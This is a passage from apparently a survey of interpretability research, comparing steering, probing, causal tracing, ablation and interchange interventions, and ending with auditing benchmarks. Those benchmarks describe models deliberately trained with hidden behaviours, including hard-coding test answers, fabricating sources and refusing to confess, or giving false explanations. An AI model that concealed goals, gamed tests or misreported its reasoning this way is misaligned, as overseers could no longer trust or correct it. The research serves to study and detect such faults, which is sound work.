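The language a model writes in is a clear case where the same direction in the activations can be used both to identify a property and to control it. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) recorded activations for at least 10,000 sentences and their translations, found the main directions along which the activations vary, and chose the one that best separated the two languages. Srivastav then changed each activation h using the formula h′ = h + αΔd, where d is the chosen direction, Δ is the average distance between the languages along d, and α sets the strength of the change. Setting α to 1 moves the average English activation to the average Chinese position along d.

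Without steering, Qwen 3.5-2B wrote almost no Chinese in the English-to-Chinese tests. Steering a single layer with α = 5 raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4%, while a random push of the same size raised it to 2.7%. In the opposite direction, steering reduced the share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random push left it at 86.6%. The method worked in seven models from four families, although the best layers differed from model to model.

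Moderate steering left most of the model's abilities intact. On 200 school science questions, it made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time and reduced its accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from badly formatted replies; among replies with a valid answer, 92.5% were correct.

These experiments also show at which layers the direction affects the output, which a probe's accuracy cannot show. When Srivastav removed the language component from early or middle layers, the model still wrote Chinese about as often as before. Removing it at the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%. Srivastav does not take this as proof that the model needs this one direction to represent language, since the model may default to English when the component is missing.

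Steering can also show how easily a model's answer changes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, gave three models 4,000 trivia questions and steered them towards a direction for "unknown". Steering raised the share of wrong answers that became "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points among answers that a model rarely repeated when asked again, but by only 2 to 5 points among those it gave almost every time.

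### A good probe can be a poor steering direction

The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose one activation is the sum of a concept, either 0 or 1, and some noise, while a second activation is just the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the concept perfectly, so the best probe has weights of 1 and −1. But only the first activation differs on average between texts with the concept and texts without it. Steering along the probe's direction also changes the second activation, which doesn't depend on the concept, and the first activation changes by only 71% of the length of the push.

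Sadeghi and Becker tested whether trained networks behave like this, using a series of directions that runs from a good probe to the difference between the two class averages:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. Σ measures how activations vary together among texts of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects for variation unrelated to the concept, as the probe in the example does, but as λ grows, this correction disappears and w approaches Δμ.

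Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on two concepts, whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. For each model and concept, they computed the direction for 13 values of λ, plus Δμ itself. They measured how well each direction separated new texts, and how much steering along it changed the model's preference for true answers or positive words. Since stronger steering usually has a larger effect, they compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

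The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, while Δμ reached only 0.60 to 0.89. The order was reversed for steering, where directions nearer to Δμ did best. The researchers then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each of three models for two concepts, giving 60 combinations. In 59 of them, the directions that steered best lay at or beyond the best probes, on the side of Δμ.

For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with Δμ. For sentiment, the probe steered about as well as Δμ, although some directions between the two worked better than either. Prediction and steering also differed when the researchers transferred directions from one model to another. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance performance, and a transferred Δμ kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect.

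In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap. They gave models conflicting instructions, such as a developer's instruction to reply in JSON, a data format, and a user's request for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only 10% of such conflicts. A probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a predictor that used only the type of conflict and the style of the instructions.

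The researchers then steered the model on four of the conflicts, where it followed the developer in 13.2% of cases without steering. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to only 15.6%, and also caused refusals and repetitive text. Steering with the average of four probes, one trained on each conflict, raised it to 53.0%, and no single probe did nearly as well. The average had almost no effect in two of the eight test conditions, including one of the two JSON conditions. The steering experiments covered only one model.

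In a study of financial choices, steering had little effect on a model's bets. Economists have found that people take more risks after a loss on paper than after one they have realised, for example by settling the account. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguished the two situations, including in new prompts. Bets were 84 Swiss francs larger for each standard deviation increase in a prompt's score along this direction. But adjusting for features of the prompts, such as the amount of money and whether it was a gain or a loss, reduced the difference to a statistically insignificant 5 francs. When Walsh and Barkett steered along the direction on 648 prompts, the median change in the bet was zero at every strength, and the mean change was slightly positive whichever way they steered.

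The model may still use the distinction, because the intervention may have been too weak or in the wrong place. Walsh and Barkett also asked the model directly whether each gain or loss was realised. Steering should have changed these answers easily, but steering one way raised the share of "realised" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it only to 12.0%. In the study of conflicting instructions, the first direction also failed while another worked, so a failed attempt at steering is only weak evidence that a model doesn't use a variable.

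Steering may not be able to change some of the properties that probes can detect. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning to predict whether its eventual answer would be correct, with an AUC of 0.758. Steering along directions taken from such probes did not improve the answers. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, which shows how full the tank is but can't be used to fill it.

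An alarm can still use the best probe, but a developer who wants to change the behaviour has to test the change itself.

### Finding a fact and editing it

The results of one kind of experiment can also predict the results of another poorly. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for where language models store facts, and found that the effects were largest, on average, in fairly early layers. They then built an editing method, ROME, which changes the weights of one such layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as a different city for the Space Needle. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored where tracing had found them.

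In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works best in the layers where tracing locates that particular fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. Tracing located many of these facts outside the range of layers that people usually edited, but edits within that range still worked on them. At ROME's usual layer, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13).

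The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded almost completely at most layers, so its success varied little between facts, which left little for tracing to predict. But the result held up with other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit closely imitated it, by making the model give the right answer to a prompt with noise added. Even then, always editing a fairly early layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

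Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up gradually over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where the information passes through during a run, but it doesn't necessarily show the best place to change it. They still credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject's name is important, and ROME also works better when applied there than at other tokens.

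The finding cast doubt on the common practice of checking claims about location by editing the proposed place and seeing whether the behaviour changed. A later paper took up the issue in its title, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). Joshi and colleagues raise a similar concern when they warn against calling an altered component *the* refusal mechanism.

### Sufficient parts, necessary parts and spare parts

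One reason for that warning is the difference between a sufficient part and a necessary one. Suppose two components, A and B, can each be on or off. In one network, the model refuses if either is on, while in another it refuses only if both are on.

| Experiment | Either is enough | Both are required |
|---|---|---|
| Both are off, and someone switches A on | the model refuses | no refusal |
| Both are on, and someone switches A off | the model still refuses | no refusal |

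An experimenter who only switches components off would miss A's role in the first network, where A is sufficient but not necessary. One who only switches them on would miss its role in the second, where A is necessary but not sufficient. Joshi and colleagues therefore support Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda's advice to patch in both directions.

They also warn against drawing conclusions about necessity from averages. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts, and 60 after a researcher removes a component. The removal must have changed the outcome for at least 20 prompts, so the component has a real effect. But the model still refuses 60 prompts without it, so it isn't necessary for refusal in general. Only a prompt-by-prompt comparison can show which refusals depended on it. (The average may also be different for unfamiliar kinds of prompts.)

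Redundant components are a particular problem for ablation. In the network where either A or B is enough on its own, removing just one of them has no effect, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. A later component may also start to contribute only when an earlier one is missing, in which case the ablation measures only the effect that remains after the rest of the network has compensated. Joshi and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 as evidence that language models can have several pathways for the same behaviour.

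A researcher can correctly predict that removing either component A or component B alone will do nothing, and still be wrong about removing both. Testing components together reveals such backup components, but the number of tests grows quickly. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and far more groups of three or four.

### Activations that the network never produces

Strong steering often puts a network in a state that no real input would cause. In all 20 full sweeps that Srivastav ran through the layers of different models, strong enough steering in the later layers led to repetitive or otherwise broken text. In the test with school science questions, strong steering made the model write all 200 replies in Chinese, but none contained a valid answer.

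An automatic checker can count broken text as a success. In one experiment on conflicting instructions, steering made the model follow the developer in 27.6% of cases according to the checker, but 98.3% of the replies were repetitive loops. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore counted only coherent replies in their main results.

Interchange interventions are safer in this respect, because the copied values come from a real input. But the combination may still be unrealistic. Imagine two activations. The first is 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output but is always 0 on real inputs. A researcher swaps the component along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, taking the base (0, 0) and the source (1, 0). The source's component along v is 1/√2, so the altered activations are

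(0, 0) + (1/√2) v = (0.5, 0.5)

The second activation is now 0.5, a value it never otherwise takes, and the output changes. The researcher might conclude that the network uses the concept, although it normally doesn't. Testing random directions would not reveal the mistake, because few of them combine the two activations in this way.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over such "dormant pathways". Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had argued that activating them can produce a false account of the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the account still lets people predict and control the model. Both sides would have a point in the example, because the researcher can predict what the swap will do but cannot use it to explain how the network behaves when nobody interferes.

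### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even realistic, carefully designed experiments may produce evidence that fits more than one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues examined networks small enough to check almost every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can build XOR from simpler steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and gives 1 if either is true.

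The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every consistent way of assigning a logical step to each neuron, and found about 536 on average. This gave more than 45,000 accounts of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with each other.

Starting from two different algorithms for XOR, the researchers looked for places in the network where interchange interventions always produced the output the algorithm predicted. They found 159 mappings between an algorithm and the network that met this standard, including some for each algorithm. A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (an IIA of 1) therefore didn't determine which algorithm the network used or where the network carried it out.

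The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, which suggests that harder tasks leave fewer alternative explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs on which an explanation could fail, but the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can list all the circuits in a chatbot, so it is unclear how serious the problem is in chatbots.

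All 85 circuits give the same outputs on the tested inputs, so any of them can be used to predict those outputs. But they may give different predictions about what happens after damage to a particular neuron, and someone who wants to know how the network computes XOR would have to choose between them. Preferring the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out in these experiments.

### When any algorithm fits any network

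Searching for a map φ makes the problem worse if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the map, any network that performs a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, that for each possible output every layer has activations that lead to it, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to stand in for the algorithm's variables.

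These assumptions help explain the result. If every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from that pattern and find the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, the map can choose activations that cause the later layers to give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

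The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn maps for Pythia language models completing sentences like "Ana and Ben met at the station. Ben gave the ticket to". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable, the order in which the names appear, to choose the right name. With a complicated map, IIA reached 100% on models that still had random weights and could not do the task at all. They measured this on examples they had not used to fit the map.

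By contrast, linear maps such as rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. This suggests that interchange experiments with linear maps can provide evidence of what a network has learned. But these experiments rely on the assumption that the network stores the relevant information linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways.

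The choice of map can also change which layers appear to contain a variable. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps found the proposed variables in the first two layers and much less clearly in the third, while nonlinear maps found them almost perfectly in all three. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

Researchers can repeat the search on randomised copies of the network, as with probes, to check whether a high score reflects anything learned in training. Even in a randomised copy, the map may correctly predict what each swap will do, but it can't explain how the copy solves the task, because the copy doesn't solve it.

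## Direct comparisons of causal and non-causal predictors on unfamiliar inputs

If causal knowledge helps people predict what a network will do, it should help most on unfamiliar inputs, where associations are most likely to fail. Two studies have tested this, and they seem to disagree. Li and colleagues found that internal patterns in small networks could predict a behaviour even while counteracting it. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that the best predictors of a language model's errors were internal features that help to cause its answers.

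### Two rules for the same brackets

Li and colleagues trained 270 small networks to label strings of brackets as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j characters of a string of length n. Two rules give the right label for every training string:

- **Counting rule:** the string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- **Nesting rule:** the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before one has opened.

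| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | true | true | training and familiar tests |
| `(()(()` | false | false | training and familiar tests |
| `())(()` | true | false | unfamiliar tests only |

The last string breaks the nesting rule at its third character, where it has one opening bracket and two closing ones.

The networks had one to three layers and differed in a few training settings and in their random starting points. All of them labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, so tests on those strings would not have revealed how they differed on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar strings, one group followed the counting rule and another mostly followed the nesting rule. Another 18 networks, all with a single layer, called an unfamiliar string true if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar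 strings, because it gives the wrong label for many of them. A random choice, such as the order of the training examples, could change a network's score on unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points.

### Forecasting the rule from attention

The networks are Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A Transformer contains attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, a head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens so far and copies more information from the tokens that get a larger share. Researchers can record these shares like any other activations.

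Li and colleagues looked at the attention from the end of each string, where the network gives its answer. They call a position a violation if the string has more closing than opening brackets up to that point. Some heads reliably separated violations from other positions, and nearly all of these were of two types:

- A violation-detecting head gives more attention to violations.
- A sign-matching head gives more attention to positions of the same kind as the last one. If the string ends in a violation, violations get more attention, and otherwise the other positions do.

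The unfamiliar strings all end with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a head that is still sign-matching on them attends more to the positions that are not violations.

Both types of head keep track of nesting, so Li and colleagues predicted that a network with either type would follow the nesting rule. They identified the heads from familiar strings alone. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head gave the nesting rule's answer on most unfamiliar strings. But only 68% of the networks that gave this answer on most unfamiliar strings had such a head. The absence of a head is weaker evidence than its presence because a network can also check nesting by spreading its attention evenly.

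In Li and colleagues' tests, internal evidence from the heads predicted better than training settings only when the networks had a new combination of settings. When the networks were split at random into a group for fitting predictors and a group for testing them, the heads gave an AUC of 0.85. A predictor that used only the number of layers, the number of heads and one other training setting reached 0.95. On networks with a combination of settings that was missing from the fitting group, the predictor based on settings fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the heads still gave 0.73.

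Understanding the heads may not have been essential, though. A predictor based on general statistics, such as how concentrated each head's attention was, reached 0.88 and 0.75 in the same two tests without any information about nesting.

### Removing the attention patterns

To test whether the heads cause the nesting behaviour, Li and colleagues made every head in a network spread its attention evenly. On unfamiliar strings, networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often, while networks with sign-matching heads followed it more often. The presence of a sign-matching head therefore predicts that a network will follow the nesting rule, even though the head makes the network follow it less often. Changing one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

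However, this result depends on how the heads were sorted. The forecasts used heads sorted by their behaviour on familiar strings. The result about sign-matching heads used their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, where a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings had switched to favouring violations. When heads were sorted by familiar behaviour, removing the attention patterns tended to make nesting worse for both types, so the feature a forecaster could observe in advance usually did support the rule. Heads that were sign-matching on unfamiliar strings were also associated with the nesting rule, so a correlate can oppose the behaviour it predicts, but the evidence for this is narrower than it first appears.

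The experiment also shows that ablations on familiar inputs can mislead. Making all attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so someone who tested only those strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. The effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

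They offer two possible reasons why a head that opposes the nesting rule is common in networks that follow it. The head could be a side effect of learning the rule, or it could malfunction on strings unlike those in training. Under the first explanation, training is a confounder that produces both the head and the rule-following.

They repeated the study with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front outputs "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary outputs "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main clause's auxiliary, so both rules gave the correct question.

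This time the head used as a predictor was one that gave a large share of its attention to the main auxiliary, and 59 of the 79 models had such a head. Of these 59, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, and 85% of all the models that favoured the rule had the head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models, or 67%, favoured the rule, so finding the head raised the probability that a model favoured it only from 67% to 76%. Removing the attention pattern changed the results on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the head had no measurable effect for or against the rule. Li and colleagues therefore take the opposition they found in the bracket networks as proof that such opposition can happen, but they don't claim that it is common.

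### Checking whether a mechanism worked

Huang and colleagues studied one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers were correct. They used five tasks:

- picking out the name that appears only once in a short story
- deciding whether a price lies between two limits
- naming a city's country
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- following an instruction not to reveal knowledge of the Harry Potter books

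They made two unfamiliar versions of each task by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, they added typos to the price questions and gave the exam questions an extra option that read "The correct answer is A".

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has correctly computed an intermediate result that it needs for the answer. Take the story "Anna and Ben were working at the shop. Ben decided to give a book to". Earlier research had found that language models solve such problems by working out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, and then giving the name in that position. The method goes as follows:

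1. Collect familiar stories that the model completes correctly, and use interchange interventions to find the place H where it stores the position.
2. Run the model on a new story, such as one about Carla and David in which Carla gives David a book. The unrepeated name comes second. Record the activations at H.
3. Copy these activations into the run on the story about Anna and Ben. If they correctly represent "second", the answer should change from Anna to Ben.
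4. Repeat the third step with k familiar stories, and calculate how often the answer is the expected one.

With x as the new story, bᵢ as the familiar ones and S as the position, the score is

score(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ 1[ F(bᵢ; H ← H(x)) = A(bᵢ; S ← S(x)) ]

where F is again the network's answer and A the algorithm's. This is the interchange intervention accuracy for a single source input. If nine out of ten swaps give the expected name, the score is 0.9, and the model's answer to the new story is probably correct. Despite the method's name, each swap is an intervention.

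Value probing uses the same place in the network but does not copy anything:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell "first" from "second" using the activations at H in familiar stories that the model completed correctly.
2. Apply it to the new story to get a probability for each position.
3. Use the larger probability as the score.

A score of 0.98 means the activations clearly represent one of the positions. A score of 0.55 means they lie between the two, which suggests that something has gone wrong. The forecaster doesn't need to know which position is correct.

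Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common alternatives. One was the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to the words of its answer. The other was a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers, which usually read the activations at the last token of the prompt.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

On familiar prompts, knowing the mechanism gave no consistent advantage. Counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.999 for the name stories, compared with 0.935 for confidence. But the last-token probe was better for prices (0.955 against 0.907), and confidence was slightly better for exam questions (0.810 against 0.785).

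On unfamiliar prompts, counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 tests, and it raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was especially large when the researchers gave the characters in the stories the names of Chinese poets, written in Chinese. The model's own accuracy fell from 98% to 83%, and the predictors had these AUCs:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
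| Counterfactual simulation | 0.997 |
| Probe for correct answers, reading the stored position | 0.806 |
| Confidence | 0.767 |
| Value probing | 0.611 |
| Probe for correct answers, reading the last token | 0.607 |

Three of these methods use the place where the model stores the position, but their results range from 0.611 to 0.997, so knowing which activations matter was not enough to predict accurately. A possible reason is that a probe relies on a boundary fitted to familiar stories, and Chinese names may shift the activations relative to that boundary. Counterfactual simulation runs the activations through the network's later layers, so a shift that doesn't change the output of those layers doesn't affect the score.

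Confidence did about as well when the change was small. In one set of tests, the prompt gave two example cities from the same country and then asked about a city somewhere else. Some example countries misled the model much more than others:

| Country of the example cities | Model's accuracy | AUC, counterfactual simulation | AUC, best confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.932 | 0.933 |
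| India | 85% | 0.928 | 0.911 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.947 | 0.898 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.934 | 0.792 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.931 | 0.739 |

With examples from Vietnam, the model was almost as accurate as on familiar prompts, and confidence predicted its errors just as well as counterfactual simulation did. With examples from Suriname, confidence was a much worse predictor. The 8 wins out of 10 came from changes that Huang and colleagues deliberately chose to make the model less accurate. Milder changes might have favoured the simpler methods more often.

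Confidence also predicts well when answers are short and come from a fixed list, as in multiple-choice exams. The exam questions range from algebra to international law and share little except their format, so the researchers knew only a small part of the mechanism.

Counterfactual simulation also takes more work than a confidence score. It runs the model k times as often, and someone first has to find an algorithm that describes how the model solves the task. In some cases the forecaster must also know the right answer, because Huang and colleagues allow the expected position to come from either the model's answer or the new story. A forecaster who can work out the position from the story could mark the model's answer right or wrong directly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which features predict errors than about how to catch errors in practice.

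### Why causes can be poor predictors

Huang and colleagues also found features in early layers that had strong causal effects but were poor predictors of errors on unfamiliar prompts. They suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to give the right answer.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and each answer depends on an early step and a late step. The early step fails on 10 questions and the late step fails on 190 others, so 200 answers are wrong. Disabling either step would ruin every answer, so both are causes. But a forecaster who checks only the early step will find 10 of the 200 errors, for an AUC of 0.525, while one who checks only the late step will find 190, for an AUC of 0.975. (In the same way, a house can't burn without oxygen, but measuring oxygen won't help an insurer work out which houses will burn.)

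So a feature can predict behaviour without helping to produce it, as in the bracket networks. The behaviour can also depend on a feature that doesn't predict it, because a feature is useful for prediction only if it varies with the outcome across the cases in question.

Li and colleagues compared many networks and asked which rule each had learned. Any trace that training leaves in networks with one rule and not the other can help answer this, whatever the trace does in the network. Huang and colleagues instead compared many prompts given to one network. Its weights stayed the same, so a permanent trace of training couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They needed a predictor that changed from prompt to prompt, and a natural candidate was whether a necessary step had succeeded.

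de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, made both kinds of comparison. They gave 13 language models 2,000 sums, such as 44 + 22, in digits and in words. The typical model got 87.4% right in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Using a fast approximation to activation patching, the researchers found the 1% of units that contributed most to each model's answers in digits. They called this set the model's numeric circuit.

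Models that used more of the same units for digits and English words were better at sums in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish, and for Italian it was too weak to be statistically reliable with only 13 models. Within a single model, answers to sums in words were almost always wrong when the numeric circuit contributed little, and more likely to be right, though not always, when it contributed strongly. This would be expected if the circuit performs a necessary step that other steps have to follow.

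On Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit predicted correctness at least as well as probes trained on thousands of examples. But the model's uncertainty about its next token, calculated from its output probabilities, did as well or better. In English, the circuit accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness and uncertainty for 11.9%. In Spanish, the circuit accounted for 5.3% and uncertainty for 20.4%. The circuit still added some information that the other predictors lacked.

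### When the correlations would break

Li and colleagues' forecasts depend on training producing the heads and the rule together. They became less accurate for networks with new training settings, and they would also fail if someone changed the heads directly. Removing a sign-matching head's attention pattern removes the indicator that a network follows the nesting rule, but the network then follows the rule more often. A developer therefore couldn't rely on encouraging such heads to make networks learn nesting.

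Counterfactual simulation depends on the model solving new prompts in the same way as familiar ones. It could fail in at least three situations:

- The model finds the right answer by another route, so the method wrongly predicts an error.
- The model computes the intermediate result correctly but makes a mistake later, so the method misses the error.
- The model stores the intermediate result somewhere else on new prompts, so the method checks the wrong place.

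Such changes of mechanism may be common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. A circuit that accounted for a model's behaviour on one variant often failed to do so on the other. Knowledge of one model also may not apply to another. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, chose groups of attention heads by their attention patterns and removed them from three models on four tasks. No two of the twelve combinations of model and task shared both the same most important group and a similar effect from removing it.

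The dependence on a known algorithm is a greater obstacle for difficult problems, such as those in olympiad mathematics, because nobody has a complete account of how a model solves them. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announced a competition based on such problems. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the organisers change the problem in specified ways, for example by using different numbers. In early tests on one model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures varied considerably between samples, so the gap between them is uncertain.

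### Using a mechanism to find a new failure

A forecaster who knows a mechanism can also look for inputs that would disrupt it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens and can't see how long a line is, so it has to work out the length. It does this in three stages:

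1. Attention heads in the early layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break.
2. Other heads compare this number with the usual line width to estimate how much space is left.
3. Later layers compare the space with the length of the likely next word, and the model predicts a line break if the word won't fit.

The researchers confirmed the role of the character count by intervening on it. When they replaced the part of the activations that represents the count with the average for a different count, they could change whether the model predicted a line break.

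The researchers then looked at how the heads involved in counting behave in other kinds of text. These heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in records of code changes they sometimes attended to "@@", which marks the start of a changed section. This suggested that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary prose. To test this, the researchers inserted it into a sentence where the model had given a line break a probability of 0.79, keeping the line the same length. The heads attended partly to "@@", and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

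To check that this wasn't true of any odd pair of characters, they tried 180 pairs in the same place. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break somewhat but left it the most likely next token. A few had a large effect, and most of these also come from computer code. Pairs that drew more attention away from the usual place tended to lower the probability more, as expected from the mechanism.

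Few testers would have thought to try "@@", but a search through 180 pairs that used no knowledge of the mechanism also found several that worked. In this case, understanding the model mainly saved time. It would be more valuable for failures that depend on long or unusual inputs, because there are too many to search. The discovery also relied on both intervention and association. Experiments had shown what the character count does, but the researchers found the clue about "@@" by observing the heads on other text.

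### Audits with and without internal access

The forecasters in these studies knew which behaviour they wanted to predict, but an auditor checking a model for hidden faults may not know what to look for. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether access to a model's internals helps auditors find such faults.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or making up sources about AI safety. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. An audit counted as successful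 if any guess was right.

The best tools worked only with the model's text. They had a second model write many varied prompts, which the agent could have written itself but usually didn't.

| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| chat, and many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| chat, and many conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
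| chat, and many replies with the first words already written | 51.6% |
| chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools made little difference for models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. They lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points for models with the stronger training.

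Some of the internal tools found useful evidence that the agent didn't use. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming in the model's activations, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

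In other audits, internal tools made a large difference. The agent discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But two of the text-based tools did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

These figures measure how well a particular agent used each tool, not how much information the activations contain. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. The results also depend on how they created the hidden behaviours. Models trained on documents about themselves were especially likely to reveal these behaviours when asked to continue a text, but a model that developed a fault in some other way may not be.

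*Introspection Adapters* (2026) has since reported better results on the same 56 models than any of these tools achieved. An introspection adapter is a trained addition to a model that makes it describe behaviours it has learned. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models described their hidden behaviour at least some of the time. This method doesn't fit clearly on either side of the comparison, because it requires access to the model's weights, but the auditor only has to read the model's output.

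How much internal tools help auditors also depends on the fault they are looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases in clinical decisions. All three internal methods tested made racial bias easier to find, but one of them, steering, made age bias harder to find. Auditors without internal access did much better when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias.

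In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled this factor directly. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a planted rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain them. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

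When the model's explanations were truthful, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, the best internal tools, which were based on gradients, raised the agent's accuracy by three to five percentage points. These tools gave causal information by picking out the facts that affected the decision. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit, and their results mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and what values those facts had.

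Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let D be the decisions the agent has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve with the information in brackets, then

Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

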